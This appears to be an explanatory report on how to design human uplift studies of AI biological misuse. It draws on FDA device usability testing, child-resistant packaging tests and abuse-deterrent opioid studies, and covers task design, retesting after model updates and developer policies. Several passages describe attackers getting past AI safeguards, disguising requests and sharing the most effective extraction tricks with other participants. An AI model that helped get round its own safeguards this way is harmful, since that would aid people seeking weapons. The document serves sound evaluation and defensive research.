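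Participants with the same access to AI systems can use them very differently. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, some people exchanged almost no text with the systems over eight weeks, while the heaviest user exchanged 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments these systems process). Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph would have let the system comment on their cells or equipment.

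Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the researchers found no clear sign that earlier experience with AI changed how much it helped. This is weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because the researchers could run this analysis on only one task, and usage is a poor measure of skill, since people who are stuck may ask more questions. Hong and colleagues suspect that using AI effectively takes more expertise than their participants had.

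In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Some participants had experience in evaluating AI models or writing prompts, which may have contributed to the result, but so may the tasks, which required no laboratory work. The interface can also matter. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot and attributes some of its difficulties partly to a system for video, voice and text that was less polished than public products. Someone who is good with an ordinary chatbot may still have trouble using such a system.

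Researchers could measure this skill with a short, harmless exercise before the trial and assign participants so that both arms have the same mix of abilities. If skilled users gain much more than unskilled ones, the two would count as separate groups under FDA's rule.

### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whether novices or experts matter more. The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of them with doctorates in biology, would have about 300 potential attackers without such a doctorate and 0.2 with one. For experts to add as much as novices to the expected number of successful attacks, each expert's chance of success would have to rise 1,500 times as much as each novice's. A rise of 15 percentage points for experts would add only as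 much as a rise of 0.01 points for novices.

The argument fails if one necessary task still stops every novice, because their chance of success then stays at zero. Experts may have only one or two gaps for AI to fill. They can also ask better questions and notice wrong answers, whereas Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not recognize a mistake or know what to ask next. If experts benefit first, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will get its warning late.

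Advocates of studying experts also cite two past cases. A senior US biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, and people with graduate training led the biological weapons program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax case is weak evidence about uplift because the attacker succeeded without AI. Aum Shinrikyo is the better example because its biological program failed despite its trained staff, and AI might have helped them succeed.

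The experimental evidence doesn't settle whether people with more expertise gain more from AI. In OpenAI's trial, access to AI raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI, but 84 percent of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience, so the trial provides almost no evidence about experts.

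Novices are easier to study than experts because a limit such as two weeks of laboratory experience produces a fairly uniform group. Experts range from recent graduates to professors with decades of practice, so researchers would have to sort them by experience to make fair comparisons. But convenience is a poor reason to use novices to represent everyone. People with some training, such as biology graduates without a doctorate, are far more numerous than experts and much closer to success than novices. A developer that can test only one group should start with this middle group, and test novices again once AI begins to help the middle group complete the hardest tasks.

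## Deliberate misuse, and tests designed to show that users fail

Device testing was designed for users who want the product to work as its maker intended. A nurse and a pump manufacturer both want the patient to get the right dose, and testers look for design flaws that get in the way. An attacker wants something the AI developer is trying to prevent, and device testing excludes such people by definition. This is the strongest objection to using device testing as a model for misuse studies, and it applies however well researchers choose people to stand in for attackers.

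### What device testers may leave out

FDA calls the excluded conduct abnormal use. In 2016, FDA defined it as an intentional act or omission that reflects "violative or reckless use or sabotage" and that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control through user interface design. FDA reworded the definition in August 2026. According to Research Collective, the term now covers anything a user knowingly does or fails to do that goes against normal use, if the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control the risk through the interface.

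The new wording closely matches the definition in IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the usability standard. Normal use roughly means following the instructions, or following accepted practice if the device has none. FDA's old wording suggested abuse, but the new wording can also cover a nurse who knowingly skips a step to save time.

Both versions also require that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented the act by changing the interface. An article from Medtec China gives the example of a relative who changes the settings on a patient's ventilator, although she knows only a technologist should. A login would stop her, so the manufacturer can't dismiss her action as abnormal use, but it isn't normal use either. The article criticized IEC for leaving such cases outside both terms and recommended a definition closer to FDA's, but FDA has instead moved to IEC's.

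Manufacturers must assess "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO 14971, the risk management standard, defines this as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether deliberate or not. Johner Institute gives the example of a patient who shares a lancet with family members despite instructions to use it only once. The manufacturer must include this misuse in its risk analysis, but IEC's usability standard does not require manufacturers to test it. A surgeon's use of an ordinary disposable scalpel for experimental neurosurgery is outside the scope of both standards, because nobody could reasonably have predicted it. In its 2024 draft on use-related risk analysis, FDA also asked manufacturers to evaluate foreseeable misuse as far as possible, including misuse by people the product was not intended for.

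Malicious use of AI is foreseeable, since developers already publish descriptions of the attackers they expect. If an AI system were a medical device, its maker would have to assess this misuse, but the human factors guidance would not explain how to test it. FDA covers device security in a separate document, which it revised in February 2026, according to 24x7. The exclusion of deliberate misuse from the human factors guidance therefore reflects how FDA divides subjects between documents, and does not imply that such misuse is impossible to test. The objection still has force, because a method designed for cooperative users may not work without their cooperation.

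### When the user means harm

A device tester decides which tasks participants perform and in what order. An attacker chooses the target, method and tools, and might consult two AI systems and a textbook. He can also abandon a task that proves too hard or switch to a different project. A study that sets the task and supplies one AI system can measure success only under those conditions.

An attacker may also keep trying for months, whereas a patient who can't work an injector may call the pharmacy after ten minutes.

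People attempting misuse can also work together. Suppose a project requires three skills, and each of three people has a different one. A study that tested them separately would record three failures, although they might succeed as a team. AI could greatly help any of them working alone by supplying the two missing skills, but it could add little for the team.

Attackers may also hide what they can do. Device manufacturers learn a lot from complaints, because a patient who can't read a screen wants someone to fix it. An attacker who gets around an AI system's safeguards has a strong reason to keep quiet, and may disguise his requests so the developer doesn't notice them. Even in a study, a participant who worries about looking dangerous could deliberately do badly.

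Finally, attackers respond to countermeasures. When a developer blocks one kind of request, they try others, so a result may stop being true soon after researchers obtain it. This problem doesn't arise when a manufacturer redesigns a pump, because nurses aren't trying to give overdoses.

Hostile intent therefore undermines the fixed list of tasks, the single attempt, the practice of testing people one at a time, and the reliance on users to report problems. Other parts of the method don't depend on what users want, so researchers can still work out which tasks a harmful project requires, put people who would perform differently into separate groups, test the finished product, and watch what people do instead of asking their opinion. Interviews are still somewhat useful because honest volunteers can explain where they got stuck, but those volunteers can't say what a determined attacker would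 have tried next.

Besides human factors testing of devices, US regulators oversee tests of two other kinds of product that also serve as precedents. In these tests, participants' success counts against the product.

### Child-resistant packaging

US law requires many medicines and household chemicals to come in packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open but not difficult for normal adults to use properly. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has a test for each requirement.

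CPSC's *Testing procedure for special packaging* (2015) describes a test with 50 to 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. The tester takes two children at a time to a quiet spot in a familiar place, such as their nursery school, hands them identical packages and gives them five minutes to get the packages open. If either child hasn't succeeded by then, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how, and gives them five more minutes.

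For a package to pass, according to CPSC, at least 85 percent of the children must fail to open it in the first five minutes, and at least 80 percent must fail over the full ten. Testers start with 50 children and add 50 more whenever the result falls between the limits for passing and failing.

| Children tested so far | First 5 minutes: passes if opened by | First 5 minutes: fails if opened by | Full 10 minutes: passes if opened by | Full 10 minutes: fails if opened by |
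|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Up to 3 | 11 or more | Up to 5 | 15 or more |
| 100 | Up to 10 | 19 or more | Up to 15 | 25 or more |
| 150 | Up to 18 | 26 or more | Up to 25 | 35 or more |
| 200 | Up to 30 | 31 or more | Up to 40 | 41 or more |

The limits are stricter at first because a bad package might do well with 50 children by luck.

CPSC's procedure allows for several of the behaviors that make attackers hard to study. The children choose their own methods and may bang the package on the floor or pry at it. If a child hasn't tried using teeth in the first five minutes, the tester mentions that this is allowed. The two children in a test may watch each other and talk about what they are doing. When a child gets bored and stops, the tester gently encourages the child to try again.

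Misuse researchers could copy much of this. They could let participants work in teams, use any safe method they like, and continue after a first failure. They could also copy the demonstration by having an expert, halfway through the study, show participants how to get the most from the AI system. A jump in success afterwards would mean the system had seemed safe mainly because people didn't know how to use it.

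For packs that hold each pill separately, CPSC counts a child as having defeated the pack if the child gets at enough pills to cause serious injury or illness in a 25-pound child, or at more than eight, whichever number is lower. For a very toxic drug, one pill could be enough. A misuse study could also define success by potential harm, by asking whether a participant's result on a harmless task would have been good enough to matter in a real attack.

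A package that nobody could open would pass the children's test, so CPSC also requires a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. At least 90 must open the package within five minutes, and then open and properly reclose an identical one within one minute. The adults get only the printed instructions a customer would see. If someone can't open the package in the first five minutes, the tester offers two ordinary ones, and replaces anyone who can't manage those either. This screening keeps the test focused on the difficulty that child resistance adds. When testers can't tell whether the adults have closed the packages properly, they give those packages to children. If the children open more than 20 percent, every opening above that limit counts as an adult failure.

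The adults in this test used to be aged 18 to 45. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) introduced the older panel because people were replacing or leaving off caps that were hard to use, which removed the protection for children. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 232 people had replaced a child-resistant cap with an ordinary one, and 59 percent of them said they did so because the cap was hard to use. Among the 313 people who had left the cap off, 42 percent gave the same reason.

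An AI system that refused every question about biology would similarly pass a misuse test but be useless to biologists. Some of them would presumably switch to a system with weaker safeguards. A developer that adds a safeguard after a misuse study should therefore repeat the study with legitimate users to check that they can still do their work. The developer should set the required success rate in advance, as in the adults' test.

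Another way to help legitimate users is to exempt them. Manufacturers may sell one size of most nonprescription products in ordinary packaging, and patients can ask for ordinary caps on their prescriptions. But in one study that CPSC cited, 40 percent of the medicines that young children swallowed had not been bought in child-resistant packaging, though some of those may not have required it. An AI developer that gives vetted scientists a less restricted system takes a similar risk and needs to test that version too.

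### Abuse-deterrent opioids

Some manufacturers design opioid painkillers to be harder or less rewarding to abuse. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) recommends three categories of studies before such a product goes on sale.

In the first category, laboratory staff try to defeat the product's deterrent properties. They start with simple methods, move on to more sophisticated ones, and record how much effort each takes. They can stop once they succeed. FDA suggests that manufacturers sometimes ask people who abuse prescription opioids how they would defeat these properties.

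The second category is pharmacokinetic studies, which measure how much of a drug reaches the blood and how quickly. Researchers give volunteers the product both intact and after tampering, and compare it with other opioids. Speed matters because drugs that act faster tend to be more attractive to abuse.

Studies in the third category test whether people who take opioids for pleasure like the product. In the usual design, each participant receives the new product, a comparison opioid and a placebo on separate occasions, in random order and without knowing which is which. Participants rate how much they like each one, and researchers compare the average peak ratings. The comparison opioid must score higher than the placebo to show that the study can detect a drug people enjoy.

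In the later studies, researchers use the kind of tampering that released the most drug in the laboratory, so participants don't have to discover it for themselves. In a misuse study, skilled red-teamers could likewise find the most effective way of getting help from the AI system and teach it to the other participants, who would apply it to harmless tasks. Otherwise the study may show only that its participants hadn't heard of a trick that real attackers would soon learn from one another.

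FDA also warns that blocking one form of abuse may push people toward a worse one. A product that is harder to snort but no harder to inject could lead some users to inject it, which spreads more disease. As of 2015, these technologies had not been shown to deter the most common form of abuse, swallowing several intact pills. A manufacturer could therefore get an impressive result for a form of abuse that accounts for little of the harm, and a misuse study that tests only one route has the same weakness.

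FDA points out that an opioid has to deliver its drug to patients, so manufacturers may never be able to eliminate abuse entirely. AI developers face much the same problem, because an explanation that helps a vaccine researcher may also help an attacker.

### Choosing the misusers and the pass rate

CPSC and FDA both call for test participants who actually do what the agency wants to prevent. For CPSC these are small children, who open medicine bottles, and for FDA they are recreational drug users, who misuse opioids. FDA wants people with experience of the particular form of abuse under study, but advises against recruiting anyone who is in treatment for drug abuse or seeking it, because taking part could cause a relapse. Researchers studying AI misuse can't recruit terrorists in the same way.

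CPSC's choice of ages makes its test stricter. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues studied 4,496 calls to US poison centers about children who had got hold of pills and similar medicines. Nearly 72 percent concerned children aged two or younger. The children in CPSC's panels are three or four, so they are probably stronger and cleverer than most of the children at risk. If they can't open a package, younger children probably can't either.

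Misuse researchers can't simply copy this choice. CPSC doesn't compare the children with another group, so more capable children only make the test harder to pass. An uplift study depends on such a comparison, and very capable participants can distort it. A developer could run one study with capable participants, to see whether anyone can complete the task with the AI system, and another with more typical people, to measure how much difference the system makes.

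Before the main study, FDA's recreational users must also show that they can tell a real opioid from a placebo, since people who can't would add noise to the results. Misuse researchers could similarly exclude people who can't follow a basic laboratory protocol. This would give the researchers a better chance of detecting uplift, but the result would apply only to people who can follow one.

CPSC publishes exact pass rates, so a manufacturer can't look at a disappointing result and decide it is good enough. FDA sets no minimum effect for abuse-deterrent opioids because it expects the products to keep improving, and it judges each one against what is already on the market. This lets FDA raise its standard over time, but a manufacturer can't be sure in advance what result will satisfy the agency.

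AI systems change even faster than opioids, which favors FDA's approach. But AI developers run many of their own misuse studies and have money at stake in the results, which is a reason to prefer CPSC's. A reasonable compromise is to publish a number before each study and revise it on a fixed schedule.

That number should depend on how many people are likely to try and how much harm each success would do, so it should not be copied from CPSC. A package can pass CPSC's test even if 20 percent of children open it, which is tolerable because the packaging is meant to delay a child, and an adult may step in. If ten attackers each had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A safeguard that stopped 80 percent of people would be far too weak against an attack that could kill thousands.

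### Whether the tested products reduced harm

Far fewer young children die of poisoning in the United States than when the packaging rules began. Bragg (2025), in *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries*, counted 216 accidental poisoning deaths among children under five in 1972 and 17 in 2018. Packaging doesn't explain the whole decline, because child deaths from accidents of all kinds were also falling. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* adjusts for this and for changes in how much medicine people took, and estimates that the packaging of aspirin and oral prescription medicines saved about 700 children. The estimate comes from national trends, so other changes, such as better treatment for poisoning, could explain part of it. It is still reasonably good evidence that packaging that passes the test saves lives.

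Deaths have since risen again, to 97 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. The category that covers narcotics and hallucinogens accounted for 66 of the deaths in 2023, twice as many as in 2021. That category includes illegal drugs, which aren't sold in child-resistant packaging, so the increase doesn't show that the packaging has stopped working.

A more telling limitation is that people take medicines out of the packaging. In 51.5 percent of the prescription medicine cases that Agarwal and colleagues studied, someone had removed the pills from their original packaging before the child found them. People who moved medicines to another container usually chose a pill organizer, and they often said they did it to remember to take them. A package can therefore pass its test and still leave a child unprotected, because the test covers only pills that are still inside. These figures can't show how often the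 packaging itself fails, because the cases come from calls to poison centers, and people rarely call about a bottle that a child couldn't open.

The same thing can happen with AI. Developers may test a system with all its safeguards in place, while an attacker uses a copy with the safeguards removed or gets the answer from a legitimate user who posted it online.

Even when an opioid does well in studies done before sale, FDA still has a fourth category of studies, which uses data from after the product goes on sale to assess its effect on actual abuse. AI misuse researchers may never have an equivalent. CPSC can count child poisonings every year, but the worst misuse of AI would be so rare, and its perpetrators so secretive, that a developer could go years without learning whether its tests had predicted actual misuse.

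## Early tests, the final test, and retesting after a change

Because they can learn so little from real attacks, AI developers depend heavily on the tests they run before release. Device manufacturers also try to find problems before a product goes on sale, using two kinds of user test. In a formative evaluation, they watch people use an unfinished design so they can improve it. In the validation test, they check whether people can use the finished design safely.

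### How the two kinds of test differ

| | Formative evaluation | Validation test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find problems and choose between designs | Show that users can operate the device without serious errors |
| Timing | One or more times during development | At the end of development |
| Participants | Any number, and employees may take part | Representative users, generally at least 15 per group |
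| Product | Mock-up, prototype or single component | Final device, labels, instructions and training |
| Tasks | Those that look risky or depend on an undecided feature | Every critical task |
| Methods | Guided walk-throughs, thinking aloud, pauses for discussion, simulated use | Simulated use without interference, then questions and interviews |
| Consequence | Change the design and test again | Accept the design, or fix it and retest what changed |

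A pump manufacturer might start by showing a few nurses two drawings of the same screen. If they look for the hourly rate in the wrong place, the designer can move it that afternoon. FDA notes that flaws are easier and cheaper to fix at this stage than after the validation test. Early tests can also reveal critical tasks that the analysts missed, and they help the manufacturer decide what training users need and what the validation test should contain.

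Results from early tests don't apply directly to the finished product, because the prototype may differ from it and the participants, some of whom may be employees, may not resemble real users.

In misuse research, a developer can use early tests to find weak safeguards, and researchers can use them to find faults in the study itself, such as a task that is too easy.

### Walk-throughs and thinking aloud

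In a cognitive walk-through, a tester guides someone through using the device, asks questions, and encourages the person to explain any difficulty. Testers often ask participants to think aloud as they work. Suppose a nurse enters the correct rate on a pump but remarks that she chose milliliters per hour only because it was the first option. Without that remark, the tester would have recorded a success and missed the problem.

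FDA does not accept thinking aloud in a validation test because it doesn't reflect how people use a device. A nurse who has to explain each step may slow down and catch a mistake she would have made on the ward, or she may lose her place. FDA wants participants to work as independently and naturally as possible. If real users could call a help line, the test may include one, but the person answering should not be in the room or guide participants through the tasks.

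Thinking aloud could also distort a misuse study by helping the group with AI more than the group without it, because a participant who has just described a problem to a researcher has already partly worded a question for the AI system. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that uplift studies produce unusually rich logs of what people typed and what the system answered. Researchers can't tell from the logs why someone ignored good advice, but they might find out by interviewing the participant afterwards. They could therefore use thinking aloud in pilots and rely on logs and interviews in the main study.

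### When a final test turns into an early one

FDA warns that if a manufacturer skips formative evaluation and then finds flaws in the device's design during the validation test, that test "essentially becomes a formative evaluation." The manufacturer has to fix the flaws and test again. It can't promise to correct them in the next version, or claim without data that extra training or reworded instructions will solve the problem. If the fix affects only some aspects of use, the new test can cover just those.

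Repeating a test raises the chance of passing by luck. Suppose each user has a 10 percent chance of making a dangerous error. The chance that none of 15 participants makes it is about 21 percent (0.9¹⁵). A manufacturer that ran the test three times with new participants, making only cosmetic changes between tests, would have about a 50 percent chance of at least one test without the error. FDA makes passing by luck harder by expecting manufacturers to find the cause of each error and show that the change addressed it.

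If a misuse study finds dangerous uplift, an AI developer may also reasonably add a safeguard, treat the study as a pilot, and run another. But if the developer decides which studies were pilots after seeing the results, it can keep running studies until one looks reassuring. The developer should say before each study whether it is a pilot or the final test, and report both kinds.

A misuse study can also become a pilot even if no one finds a flaw in the AI system. This happens when the task proves so easy that the study is mainly useful for designing a harder task.

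### The Los Alamos pilot

The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a study of this kind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) does not mention device testing, but the pilot served much the same purpose as a formative evaluation.

The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly assigned them to two groups of five. Both groups had the internet, and one also had ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Everyone received the same equipment and materials for a three-day task, which was to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. The researchers considered the task safe for beginners and reasonably similar to procedures that a malicious person might need. Participants worked separately and had two attempts.

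| Result | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one on the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With only ten participants, chance could have produced the large gap on the first attempt. If four of the ten would have finished with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26 percent of the time. The gap also shrank to one person after the second attempt. The Los Alamos team says the results are consistent with uplift and that measuring it would take more participants.

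The help participants received also makes the results hard to interpret. When someone got stuck, an expert offered help, such as working with them to write another question for the AI system. Experts also gave brief guidance before second attempts. Such help would disqualify a validation test, but in a pilot it let the team watch more people reach the later stages. Five of the six failures on the first attempt came on the second day, which suggests that a larger study should look most closely at that day's work.

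The team also changed the AI system between rounds, much as a manufacturer changes a prototype. Earlier volunteers had used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but it repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, and most of them came to rely on text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A manufacturer makes such changes to protect users, whereas the Los Alamos team made the system more useful to people standing in for attackers. This is right for a misuse study, because real attackers would also abandon a version that didn't work.

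From this experience, the team drew up five requirements for a task, in order of importance:

1. It is safe, even when beginners make mistakes.
2. Few or no people can complete it without AI, which leaves room for uplift to show.
3. It represents something that the attacker in question would have to do.
4. It divides into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the part before.
5. Its results depend as little as possible on an observer's judgment.

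The insulin task did badly on the second requirement, since three of the five people without AI finished it, though with help. The team doubts that searching for an ideal task is worthwhile and suggests making an ordinary one harder by limiting time, leaving out materials or mislabeling samples. These obstacles could also make the task less realistic. A study with a tight deadline, which an attacker in no hurry wouldn't face, might mainly measure how much time AI saves.

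The team's broadest conclusion is that uplift studies should describe how people use AI and where it helps them, instead of aiming for statistical significance. For example, the confusion over the red button led the team to suggest that AI systems might refuse to explain how to operate common biology equipment. That safeguard would hinder beginners in legitimate laboratories, but success rates alone would not have led the team to it.

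This approach works less well when someone has to decide whether to release a model. The Los Alamos team argues that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, but Paskov and colleagues report that uplift studies increasingly inform deployment decisions. Those decisions require at least a rough estimate of the effect's size, so a descriptive pilot can prepare for a final test but can't replace it.

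### Models that change during and after a study

A pump manufacturer can meet FDA's requirement to test the final design because the pump it tests is the one it will sell. An AI system has no comparable final version. It includes the model, hidden instructions from the developer, safety filters and tools such as web search, and the developer can change any of these without telling researchers.

One of the 16 experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that when the expert's team began planning a study, publicly available models could run code and install programming tools. Later, a model with the same name refused more often, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The expert said that a three-month study with an unnoticed model update would be "comparing apples and oranges."

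If an update to the AI model reaches only some participants during a study, the AI group no longer receives a single treatment. If everyone gets the update on the same day, the comparison with the group without AI may still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system instead of one model. An update is unlikely during an afternoon's experiment and much more likely during a study that lasts several months.

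Even if the model doesn't change during a study, the results start to become outdated as soon as the study ends. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and the paper appeared in 2026. Researchers can easily rerun a multiple-choice benchmark on a new model, but they need new participants to repeat an uplift study. One expert also said that the same group would perform differently if tested six months later, because its members would know more about using AI.

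Another expert thought that researchers often confuse how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they could use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know how well people could use it after that practice, but most studies are designed to measure how well they can use AI now. Teaching participants the best known techniques would bring a study closer to what the developer needs, though it can't account for techniques that users haven't discovered yet.

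The experts' most direct remedy is for developers to guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study, label every version clearly, and give researchers secure access to old ones. This would solve the problem of updates during a study, and it requires little of the developer beyond keeping an old model running. It wouldn't make the results apply to the next model, and researchers would have to take the developer's word that nothing had changed unless they could verify it.

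The experts had other suggestions:

- **Using AI agents in pilots.** Agents could attempt the tasks before people do, quickly exposing badly designed ones. The only interviewee from an AI company proposed this. It would save time, but an agent won't misread a dial or contaminate a sample as a beginner might.
- **Studying staged releases.** When a company gives a new product to some customers before others for practical reasons, researchers can compare the two groups. This suits research on productivity. It is a poor way to study catastrophic misuse, which is too rare to count and which developers want to prevent before release.
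- **Analyzing the data afterwards.** Researchers can use the logs to check what each participant actually did and adjust for some of the differences. Paskov and colleagues regard this as an addition to good design, not a substitute.

These are proposals that Paskov and colleagues did not test. They contacted 53 experts and conducted 16 interviews in July and August 2025. They heard little from the people who would have to provide the fixed versions, because only one interviewee was from an AI company.

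### FDA's four decision points

Device manufacturers change their products too, though less often. FDA's May 2026 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding how much human factors information to submit. FDA's slides from the July town hall set out the flowchart's four questions, called decision points.

| Decision point | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a change to an authorized device, or a new device with an interface like that of one the manufacturer already sells? | Go to B | Go to C |
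| B | Does anything change in the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labeling? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? | Go to D | Category 2 |
| D | Given the interface's history and complexity and the existing risk controls, should the manufacturer submit validation data? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

For Category 1, the manufacturer sends a conclusion and a short summary. For Category 2, it adds a rationale for leaving out test data and describes the users, the interface and known problems. For Category 3, it must send a full report, including the use-related risk analysis and the results of a validation test.

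Two changes to an implanted infusion pump, which a doctor programs from a separate device, show how the questions work. In the first, the manufacturer enlarges the drug reservoir. The labeling and software have to state the new volume, so the answer at B is yes. But the drug's concentration, the dose calculation and the programming stay the same, so the change affects no critical task. The answer at C is no, and the pump is in Category 2.

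In the second example, the manufacturer replaces the programmer's single-color screen with a small touchscreen tablet that has new menu icons. This changes the interface, the training and the labeling, and it affects critical tasks. At D, the manufacturer has to consider that the interface is complex and that users have a history of errors with it. The pump is in Category 3, and FDA expects a new validation test.

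Decision point D leaves the most room for judgment. Lenz asks whether every complex interface will need test data, or whether a long record of safe use could be enough. FDA staff said at the town hall that the considerations have no fixed ranking. Lenz adds that, in her firm's experience, FDA reviewers expect to see human factors results, so a company that omits them should be ready to provide them.

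FDA staff confirmed that the categories determine only what a manufacturer submits. For the testing itself, the 2016 guidance advises basing any retest on a risk analysis of the change. The test can be limited to the tasks and interactions that the change affects. When a change is meant to correct a known problem, FDA also suggests showing participants the old and new designs together and asking whether the new one could cause other difficulties.

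### A better algorithm behind the same screen

FDA's example for Category 1 is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. The manufacturer improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface. The answer is yes at A and no at B, so the manufacturer submits no new user test data. FDA's sample statement for this case is two paragraphs long.

An AI developer that followed the same flowchart could replace its model with a far more capable one and do no new misuse testing. The chat window, the users and the instructions would stay the same, so the answer at B would again be no. But the new model might help people with a necessary task that had stopped them before.

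FDA's example suggests that a better model doesn't change a chatbot's interface, even though it changes the answers the user reads. A better detection algorithm also changes what the doctor sees, because it marks lesions that the old one missed, but FDA still treats the interface as unchanged.

The rule makes sense for devices because FDA's human factors guidance is about errors in use. A doctor who knows how to respond to a mark on the screen can respond the same way when the marks are more accurate, and other kinds of testing can measure the algorithm's accuracy. In a misuse study, researchers mainly need to examine what the model can do, so the question at B has to include it.

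The original list still matters, because a new interface can also make an AI system more or less helpful to an attacker, as the Los Alamos team found. The adapted question at B would be whether the developer has changed the model's capabilities, the tools it can use, its safeguards, its interface, or who has access to it. The question at C would be whether the change could plausibly help someone complete a necessary task. Neither FDA nor Paskov and colleagues propose this version.

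Limiting a retest to the affected parts would also be harder. A new touchscreen affects the tasks people do on it. Training a model to write better code might also improve its planning or its ability to diagnose failed experiments, so the developer can't easily tell which misuse tasks to leave out. A change to a filter that covers a single subject is closer to the pump example, and a smaller retest might be enough.

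### When developers and the EU call for a new evaluation

AI developers and the European Union already have rules for re-evaluating models, which apply whether or not the interface has changed. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life and calls for continuous assessment of whether safeguards work. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act, which gives developers a strong reason to sign.

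According to the law firm Kennedys in *Transparency, copyright, security*, developers carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations at set trigger points and reassess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The lighter evaluations will presumably rarely involve human participants, because uplift studies take so long.

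Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on a regular schedule. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* describes version 3.0 of the company's policy, from February 2026, under which it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and keeps these reports. In its recommendations for the whole industry, it notes that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release.

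That is sensible for minor updates, but someone has to decide when a model has become too capable for the category. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Outsiders also have limited power to challenge its judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy guaranteed an independent review only if two conditions were both met. The model had to be "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic had to consider its own report significantly redacted. By contrast, a device manufacturer that leaves out test data has to expect questions from FDA.

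Running a human study for every release isn't realistic. The Los Alamos team estimates that designing, running and interpreting one could take weeks to months. It recommends running a few large studies, recording exactly where AI helps people, and turning those points into automated tests that developers can run on every new model. For example, developers might show the model a photograph of a failed step and ask what went wrong.

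A jump in a model's score on such tests would be a good reason to run a new human study, but a steady score would be weaker evidence that a developer could skip one. The tests would be based on problems that people had with older models, so they could miss new kinds of help. They also wouldn't show whether a beginner could follow the model's advice.

The developer also has to choose which earlier model to compare the new one with. Suppose it runs a human study whenever a model scores ten points higher than its predecessor on the automated tests. Five releases that each gain four points would never trigger a study, although the fifth would score 20 points higher than the last model used in one. If the developer instead compared each release with the last model used in a human study, the third would trigger a new study. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the general danger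 a "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually shifting reference point hides a large change. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem in one place, where it describes AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. There, it gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what to compare against.

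## Simulated use, knowledge questions and safe stand-in tasks

AI developers can run only a few human studies, so they have to choose the tasks carefully. Asking people how they would do a task is quick and safe, but watching them do it is usually better evidence that they can. Medical device testers face the same choice, and the FDA advises them on when to ask and when to watch.

### Staging a validation session

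In simulated use, participants perform real tasks under realistic but safe conditions. The device may be switched off or connected to a manikin instead of a patient. FDA asks the manufacturer to reproduce only those features of the setting that, based on its risk analysis, could change how people use the device. For a hospital pump, these might be dim light, several alarms sounding at once, and a second task that the nurse has to attend to at the same time.

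Before the test, the manufacturer writes down what counts as success on each task. Otherwise, a tester who sees a nurse enter the right rate on the third try would have to decide on the spot whether she passed.

Participants then work alone. If real users would have the instructions, participants have them too, but the tester doesn't tell anyone to read them, because a test in which everyone studied the manual would miss the errors of people who don't. If the manufacturer wants opinions on the instructions, it asks for them after the simulated use. FDA also bans thinking aloud, which helps keep behavior natural.

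The test must include every critical task. Tasks that normally follow one another, such as setting up a device, calibrating it and entering data, can form a single scenario. If a device has too many critical tasks for one session, the manufacturer can spread them over several.

The number of attempts should also match real life. Someone using a public defibrillator in an emergency won't get to practice first, so FDA recommends a single session for that device. If a device takes practice, participants may use it several times, as long as the tester collects results and interview data for each use. Testers should time a task only if speed matters to the patient, as it does with a defibrillator.

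The test should include rare situations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. For example, a person could use a glucose meter like the one that displayed E-5 for two different problems and go years without a reading above 600, and a test with only ordinary blood samples would never have triggered the code. FDA acknowledges that such scenarios are hard to identify in advance. Research Collective lists no change to any of this advice in the August 2026 revision.

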